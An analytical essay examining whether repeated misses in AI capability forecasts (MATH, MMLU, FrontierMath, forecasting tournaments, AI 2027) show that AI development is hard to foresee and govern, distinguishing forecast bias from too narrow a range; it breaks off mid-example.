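# Being surprised by AI progress as evidence that AI development is hard to anticipate and govern

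## The argument from missed forecasts, and the terms it uses

In the late summer of 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7% on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, by the end of June 2022. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor whose research group ran the forecasting contest, reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3%.

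Forecasters have misjudged AI progress on other occasions too, more often underestimating it than overestimating it. Some writers on AI safety see this record as a reason for alarm in itself. They argue that if nobody can foresee what AI systems will be able to do, then regulators, laboratories and safety researchers cannot prepare in time, and a catastrophe becomes more probable. Others conclude from the same record that people who cannot predict a test score ten months ahead have little credibility when they estimate the odds of human extinction, and that governments should not act on such estimates.

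"Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of mass death, or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Authors draw the line in different places, so their estimates do not always cover the same outcomes.

### The argument in six steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Forecasts of AI progress keep failing.
2. AI development is therefore hard to foresee.
3. Governing AI requires foresight, because laws, safety tests and research programmes take time to prepare.
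4. Safeguards will therefore tend to arrive after the capabilities that call for them.
5. Late safeguards make a catastrophe more probable.
6. Society should therefore take precautions before anyone can prove the danger.

The clearest statement of the argument is in Grey and Segerie (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. In a section headed "Unpredictability", they review the MATH result and several later surprises, and conclude that unpredictability "amplifies all other AI risks". By an amplifier they mean a condition that makes other harms more likely and more severe but is not itself a harm. Their other examples are races between developers, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination. They propose that companies base release decisions on forecasts that are too low and governments assume gradual progress, so dangerous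 capabilities appear before adequate safety measures exist. Grey and Segerie name no company or government that planned in this way, so in their account steps 3 and 4 are plausible but unsupported by examples. For step 6, they argue that after an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover, nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake.

Studies of how governments prepare for emergencies support step 3. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method as "predict-then-act", in which officials rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. As an example of its failure, they note that an influenza pandemic headed the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for transmission by people without symptoms, which turned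 out to be the defining feature of COVID-19. They see a partial solution in the promises some AI developers have made to take a stated measure if a model shows a stated capability. Such a promise does not require anyone to predict a date, but someone must think of the capability beforehand and settle who will act and with what powers. "Foresight" in step 3 can therefore mean knowing when something will happen or only knowing what might happen, and it is much easier to list possibilities than to predict dates.

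Step 4 raises the question of whether unpredictability is what makes safeguards late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, introduced the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. That first edition attributed the dilemma to both the pace and the unpredictability of advances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes pace, because capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A regulator who needs three years to write a rule will be late for a capability that arrives in two, even if everyone saw it coming. A forecast can also be badly wrong without harming safety if the capability arrives later than expected, since the safeguards are then early.

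### What a forecast is, and how it can go wrong

A probability forecast assigns chances to outcomes instead of naming a single one, as in "There is a 70% chance that some AI system will score above 50% on this test by 31 December 2027." For a quantity such as a test score, a forecaster can spread probability over the range of possible values. The middle of that distribution serves as a point estimate, and a 90% credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result.

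A forecast miss, or surprise, is an outcome to which a dated, recorded forecast gave low probability. A large gap between the outcome and the point estimate is not enough to make it a miss. In the 2021 contest, the forecasters' point estimate for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Steinhardt pointed out that a gap of that size might have fallen well within the range the forecasters thought likely, but when he checked their full distribution, he found the result far out in its tail, which made it a miss. The same score would not have surprised someone whose forecast had a wider range.

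Most of these forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. Benchmarks suit forecasters because a score settles whether a forecast was right, but it may reveal little about what a system can do outside the test. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that performance on exams does not even allow them to predict whether AI will replace workers. The missed forecast on MATH was about a test score, so it takes a further argument to show that forecasters also failed to anticipate anything a regulator would want to control.

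Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days she gave a 30% chance of rain. Someone who states 90% intervals is well calibrated if nine in ten of them contain the truth. A single miss cannot show poor calibration, because one result in ten should fall outside a 90% interval.

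Forecasts can be biased or have the wrong spread, and the two problems need different corrections. Bias is an average error in one direction, which shifting the forecasts would correct. Spread is the width of the range a forecast allows, measured by the standard deviation. If a forecast follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 95% of the probability lies between 40% and 60%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the same share lies between 20% and 80%.

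*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates the difference. It compares median forecasts with results on several benchmarks, four of them scored in percentages. Forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, and the result was 80.9%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 40% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the results were 72.6% and 40.7%. The results exceeded the forecasts by about six and a half points on average. That is the bias in this small sample, and a forecaster could remove it by adding six and a half points to every forecast. Her forecasts would then be more than 13 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and more than 13 points too low on Cybench. No uniform shift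 can remove errors like these, so she can only state a wider range. Four results are far too few to estimate either the bias or the spread of the errors with any confidence, but the arithmetic is the same for a long record.

The inference from step 1 to step 2 depends heavily on this distinction. Errors that all go in the same direction are, on their face, evidence of bias, which people can correct once they know of it. Grey and Segerie write of "unpredictability", but most of the evidence they cite is of consistent underestimation.

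Step 2 is a claim about predictability, which is how narrow a range a well-calibrated forecaster could give for a stated quantity at a stated distance in time. Predictability may differ greatly between quantities, even for the same technology. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, based an earlier and narrower version of the argument on this difference in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They noted that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular skills can improve abruptly. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues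 compare this to weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that smooth improvement in overall performance makes large models a safe investment and so speeds up development, while jumps in specific abilities make it hard to anticipate what a new model will do once people use it. The paper discusses harmful outputs and unforeseen uses, but does not extend the argument to catastrophe.

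### What one surprise can change

The most familiar response to a result like the one on MATH is to conclude that powerful AI will come sooner. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) report in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus moved their date for the first "truly general AI" from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The argument from missed forecasts needs something other than an earlier date, as an invented case helps show.

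Suppose a forecaster thinks that powerful AI will most likely arrive around 2045, with an 80% interval from 2032 to 2070. She also gives a 60% chance that adequate safeguards will be in force by then. A large surprise on a benchmark could move her in any of three ways:

- **The expected date.** She moves her central estimate from 2045 to 2040 and shifts the interval with it.
- **The uncertainty about the date.** She keeps 2045 as her central estimate but stretches the interval, so that it now runs from 2028 to 2085.
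- **Confidence in institutions.** She leaves the dates alone and lowers the chance of adequate safeguards from 60% to 45%, because she has learned that the people responsible for them plan around forecasts that fail.

She may make all of these changes at once, but each needs its own justification and supports a different response. An earlier date is a reason to hurry, a longer interval is a reason to favour plans that would work across many possible dates, and lower confidence in institutions is a reason to change how they plan. Lengthening the interval in both directions also puts more probability on very early arrival, when safeguards are least likely to be ready, even if the central estimate stays the same.

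Cases where progress was slower than forecast help to separate these updates. In the 2021 contest, progress fell somewhat short of the forecast on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of image recognition on pictures altered to fool the system. This shortfall suggests later dates, whereas the MATH result suggests earlier ones. Both results suggest that forecasters cannot see far ahead, though the shortfall is weaker evidence for this. A writer who counts only the fast surprises is therefore arguing about dates, even if the argument is presented as one about how hard AI is to forecast.

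### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory limits what anyone can consistently believe about their own future surprises. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave the limit the name it usually has in this debate; mathematicians call it the law of total expectation. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

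Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis now, P(H|E) is its probability if the evidence appears, and P(H|not E) is its probability if the evidence does not appear. A coherent present probability equals the average of the probabilities one might hold later, each weighted by the chance of holding it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2035. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some system will pass a certain demanding test next year. If one does, she will raise her 30% to 62%. If none does, she will lower it to 22%. Her average estimate after the test is 0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 22% = 12.4% + 17.6% = 30%, the same as her current one. Her beliefs are coherent even though she thinks her next revision has an 80% chance of being a drop. She expects no net change, because the likely drop of 8 points and the unlikely rise of 32 balance when weighted by their probabilities.

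The same rule holds for estimates of quantities. Suppose that after the MATH result a forecaster says that scores will keep beating her estimates by ten points on average. She should then add ten points to her estimates today. After that she may still expect to miss by ten points, but she won't know whether her estimates will be too high or too low. A coherent forecaster can therefore expect to be surprised, but not in a known direction. Whether a long run of revisions in one direction proves incoherence is disputed, since bad luck can also produce such a run.

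This casts doubt on step 1. A person can't go on believing that "forecasts will keep falling short" about her own forecasts without changing them. She can believe it about other people's forecasts, but then she is claiming to foresee AI progress better than they do, which is hard to reconcile with step 2.

The rule also guards against counting every outcome in favour of one conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both fear and the absence of fear counted as proof of guilt. If forecasts that miss in either direction are evidence that AI development is unpredictable, accurate forecasts must be evidence against it. The median forecast for FrontierMath, which was less than a point from the result, should therefore be counted along with the 20-point error on Cybench.

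### Three responses to the record

Grey and Segerie hold that unpredictability adds to the danger, so they largely accept the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the outcome of AI development is predictable even though the path is not. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons without being able to say when the first would be ready, and they claim to be in a similar position with smarter-than-human AI, which they consider lethal whenever it comes. Their case for precaution therefore does not depend on steps 1 to 5. The response furthest from both is that failed or untestable forecasts discredit risk estimates as a basis for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a version of this response limited to extinction, for which they find no comparable past events, no reliable theory and no way to check a forecaster's skill. They still see a use for forecasts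 of AI milestones, and they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and to reject restrictions on AI development.

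## Checking what was forecast and what happened

Anyone can check step 1 of the argument, that forecasts of AI progress keep failing, against the record. The strongest evidence comes from contests and surveys in which people wrote down predictions and someone later scored them. Lists of surprises compiled afterwards are weaker evidence because they leave out the times when AI did roughly what people expected.

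### How to check a claimed surprise

Six questions help to decide whether a reported surprise was a forecast miss.

1. Did anyone write down a dated forecast beforehand? The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Grey and Segerie quote, has said that he once expected human-like AI to take hundreds of years. That is good evidence of his astonishment, but nobody can score it.
2. What probability did the forecast give to the result? If forecasters gave an outcome a 25% chance, its arrival is unremarkable. If they gave it 2%, they missed.
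3. Who made the forecast, and what did they know at the time? Machine-learning researchers, generalist forecasters and company executives have quite different records.
4. Who measured the result, and under what rules? When OpenAI released its model o3, the company reported about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's own tests gave 18.7%.
5. What did the same forecasters get wrong in the other direction?
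6. Why do people remember this forecast? If someone makes 69 perfectly calibrated forecasts with 90% intervals, about seven results will still fall outside them, and a list of only those seven would look like a scandal.

Grey and Segerie's chapter shows why it helps to check claims about forecasts against the original source. They write that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in the 2023 round of Jacob Steinhardt's contest, and cite results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts. A result at the 41st percentile means that he had put 41% of his probability on lower scores. Both results were therefore near the middle of his range, one slightly below what he expected and the other slightly above. Grey and Segerie add that experts did even worse than other forecasters, but Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, concluded that experts did better.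 They also give a later example, a jump from 5% to 87.5% on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI, but cite no dated forecast for it.

### The contests of 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt recruited 60 to 70 people for the 2021 contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. In the first year, the results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. AI systems scored 75.3% on Something Something v2, a video-recognition test, against a forecast of 73.0%, and 66.6% on adversarial CIFAR-10, against a forecast of 70.4%.

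The contestants were not the only ones who underestimated progress. Their prize money came to about $80 a person for each benchmark, and on some questions the website limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have hurt their forecasts. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which worked without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that any system would beat 50.3% on MATH even by 2026, and a system reached that score in 2022. No machine-learning researchers had registered forecasts to compare, but Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the contestants did.

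The forecast for MATH was so far off partly because of timing. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, and the paper describing it appeared within a day of the deadline. The best published score before it was about 7%, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. If the paper had come out a week later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had also predicted 21% for June 2023, and the score by then was 69.6%, so their forecast for the following year would still have been far too low.

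In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. Scores reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range even though they had an extra month. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts in a separate tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (people selected for a proven record on many kinds of question), and Hypermind last. He warned that his record covered only two questions. Everyone forecasting that summer had also just seen MATH scores jump from 7% to 50%, which made another large gain easier to imagine.

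*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, draws on this contest to argue that researchers should track the calibration of each type of forecaster separately to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight.

Surveys of researchers cover skills that benchmarks leave out. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach a list of milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Progress was slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language. They expected AI to write simple Python programs such as a sorting algorithm around 2026, and it did so in 2021.

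The 2022 survey took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its forecasts were worse. Experts thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert. Planned Obsolescence judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey. This is stronger evidence of misjudgment than the MATH result because these experts had already seen the benchmark surprises of 2022, but it is also weaker because there is no agreed test for whether a model writes a good enough essay.

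### A tournament with no overall lean

The evidence looks different when a tournament covers more than benchmarks. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

He looked at where each result fell in the crowd's distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated and unbiased, results should fall evenly across the percentiles, with as many near the 10th as near the 90th. A statistical test across all 69 questions found no departure from that pattern. When he split the questions by subject, the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain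 the difference.

The forecasts had no overall lean, but they were not very good. About 70% did better than a forecaster who spread probability evenly over the permitted range. On Metaculus's scoring rule, where higher is better, they averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of the same form. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

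Prieto doubts that all of these questions bear on AI. The ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which supplied some of the computing questions, mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on when academic conferences are held. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after. His analysis is still the best correction to a list of remembered surprises, because the questions were written before anyone knew the answers.

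### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

Four of these concern AI benchmarks or competitions. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. For the other three, superforecasters put the probability of the scores that AI reached at 9.3% for MATH, 7.2% for MMLU and 20.1% for QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, while the experts put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters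 clearly missed on at least three of the four. The experts missed on the Olympiad, but their probabilities on the other three were low but respectable.

Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' initial distribution for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%. He attributed this to their failure to foresee Minerva, though he said they may have run out of time. The experts may have heard about the Minerva paper before they submitted their forecasts.

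Both groups underestimated AI progress but expected too much of clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general habit of expecting too little change therefore cannot explain why both groups underestimated AI progress.

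FRI also compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either one. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than trend extrapolation. FRI notes that the algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions.

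FRI also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including the risk of extinction.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the results, the AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, 73% claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group was unlikely to expect too little from AI.

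On the four benchmarks compared earlier, some forecasts were too high and others too low. Respondents also forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1. Their median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident, because the median was about 30% below the result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

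The same forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Although the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, Epoch AI calculated that a forecaster who assumed revenue would triple from the correct one would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

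Some respondents also gave 80% credible intervals, and Epoch AI counted how many contained the result.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |

The average across the seven questions is about 77%, close to the 80% that a well-calibrated group would reach.

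The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from "low" to "medium" and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy. OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which respondents had given a 30% chance. This is weak evidence of surprise, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often and a rating depends on the company's judgment as well as the model's ability. A 2025 FRI study of AI-enabled biological risk is stronger evidence. Epoch AI reports that superforecasters and biology experts in the study drastically underestimated how much help AI models could give.

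FRI now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd (2026), a panel member, scored some of its forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best system reached 53% a year before that.

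The panel also forecast the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures it for software work. Most of the panel expected the horizon at 80% success to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it reached that level in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

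Todd's largest example comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have yet to validate it, which may take years, so the forecast is probably wrong but can't be scored yet. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He advocates short timelines, but he publishes the forecasts he got wrong, and he says most people, including him, correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment.

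In cybersecurity, a government's own estimates fell behind AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, measures the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

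AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and says that it is not a prediction, so models that exceeded the curve did not strictly falsify a forecast. The measurement is also limited for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take eight hours or more, few of those have timings from human experts, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. To check whether any single model drove the pre-Mythos estimate, AISI left out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

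### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that describes developments year by year up to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote it with colleagues, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that speed, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

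The figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse guide. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Revenue, however, was higher than forecast. Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. He also notes that the scenario described the path its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Progress slower than the scenario is therefore a weaker kind of error than missing a median, and is an error only if they had also given slower paths a low probability.

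Naam makes a harsher comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that would take a person months. Data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work show AI succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the scenario was more than a hundred times too high, and that an extrapolation from benchmark scores was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The gap widened between June and October 2026.

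Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam allows for that and for badly specified tasks, but a large gap remains. The forecasters had said that benchmark times and real working times might diverge, so their error was in how far.

Well-known figures in AI have also predicted too much too soon, although Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and one had come true. The four failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's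 that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Selecting for loudness creates the opposite bias to that in the lists of memorable surprises, so this record is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, which another record lists as a surprise that had been given a 2.3% chance.

In biology, another counterexample comes from a 2026 laboratory trial, which found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help. Anyone who took OpenAI's "high" rating as a forecast that beginners would soon succeed at lab work would have expected otherwise, though the result may not apply to newer models. On Metaculus, the community's forecast date for "weakly general AI" has moved later. Because this is a revised forecast and not an outcome, it shows only that revisions can go in either direction.

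### Surprises in November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in the autumn of 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasters' dates had hardly moved. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027.

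In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

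Several informed people had expected much less. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given what happened about a 4% chance, which counts as a miss by the definition used here. Mowshowitz was unsurprised, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

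The outcome is harder to establish than a benchmark score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain much of it.

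Lifland and colleagues now place the speed-up from AI research help five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the grades of 65% and 75%, which cover a set of other measures, because a scenario can be behind on one quantity and ahead on another.

In February 2026 FRI's panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. The median estimate was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By November, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters already equalled or beat top humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup.

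That is a blogger's report, and FRI has not formally settled the question. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, had warned months earlier in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a win might mean little. It pointed out that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024 and that when many AI systems are tested often, one of them has a good chance of passing by luck.

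### The record in one table

The table leaves out forecasts that have no outcome yet. "Too low" and "too late" mean that people expected less than happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Direction | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest: MATH 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too low | Benchmark |
| 2021 contest: MMLU 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low | Benchmark |
| 2021 contest: adversarial CIFAR-10 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high | Benchmark |
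| 2021 contest: Something Something v2 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly low | Benchmark |
| Steinhardt, 2022: MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts | About right | Benchmark |
| AI Impacts, 2022: school essays years away | Within months | Too late | Practical skill |
| Metaculus tournament: 69 questions | Benchmarks higher, computing power and papers lower | No overall lean | Mixed |
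| 2022 tournament: Olympiad gold, 2.3% and 8.6% | Happened, July 2025 | Too low | Competition |
| 2022 tournament: superforecasters gave 7% to 20% on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | Happened | Too low | Benchmark |
| 2025 survey: RE-Bench 1.1 | 1.13 | About right | Benchmark |
| 2025 survey: FrontierMath 40% | 40.7% | About right | Benchmark |
| 2025 survey: OSWorld 60% | 72.6% | Too low | Benchmark |
| 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified 88% | 80.9% | Too high | Benchmark |
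| 2025 survey: Cybench 62% | 82% | Too low | Cyber benchmark |
| 2025 survey: 30% chance of a higher weapons-risk rating | Happened | Somewhat low | Company's risk rating |
| 2025 survey: revenue $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low | Money |
| 2025 survey: public concern 2% | About 0.6% | Too high | Public opinion |
| FRI panel: 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April | Too late | Benchmark |
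| FRI panel: revenue $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too low | Money |
| Todd: FrontierMath 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too low | Benchmark |
| AISI: cyber horizon doubles every 8, then 4.7 months | Newer models faster than both | Too slow | Cyber trend |
| *AI 2027*: pace of progress | About 65%, later 75%, of prediction | Too fast | Composite |
| *AI 2027*: AI completes months-long tasks by late 2026 | Minutes, inside OpenAI and Google | Too high | Real research work |
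| Kokotajlo: about 4% on the acceleration seen at Anthropic | METR estimates 1.9 times | Too low | Research speed |

Short-run benchmark forecasts by informed people improved between 2021 and 2025. In the 2021 contest, the crowd's 90% intervals missed two of the four results. In the 2025 survey, at least 70% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result on every benchmark. The comparison is rough because the 2025 respondents were mostly people who worked in AI and expected it to move fast. The improvement also may not have lasted. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was accurate to within a point, but scores then passed what the panel expected for the end of 2026 months before that date.

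Cyber capability, biological risk and revenue exceeded the expectations even of people who predicted rapid progress. The biological case is the weakest of the three, because the laboratory trial is evidence against it. The overestimates were mostly about outcomes that depend on other people's choices or messy work, such as public opinion, research inside companies and the workforce. Revenue is a large exception, since it also depends on people's choices but was underestimated.

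Counting rows would still overstate the number of independent surprises, which is perhaps half the number of rows. The 2022 MATH miss and the superforecasters' low early numbers in the persuasion tournament both trace to Minerva, and the FrontierMath, time-horizon and Anthropic rows all reflect the faster progress of 2026.

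## Telling a wrong average from too narrow a range

The size and direction of each forecast error help to tell bias from too narrow a range; counting the misses is not enough. Only too narrow a range supports step 2 of the argument, that AI development is hard to foresee.

### Two forecasters with five errors each

To compare errors on different questions, a scorer can divide each one by the standard deviation that the forecaster stated:

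error = (result − forecast) / stated standard deviation

If a forecaster predicted a score of 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points and the result was 65%, her error is +1.5 standard deviations. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's errors, measured this way, average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1.

Suppose that Ana and Ben have made five forecasts each.

| | Ana | Ben |
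|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.5, 2.0, 0.5, 1.8, 1.2 | 2.5, −1.5, 2.0, −2.2, 1.2 |
| Average error | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Scatter around that average | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Results outside the 90% interval | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

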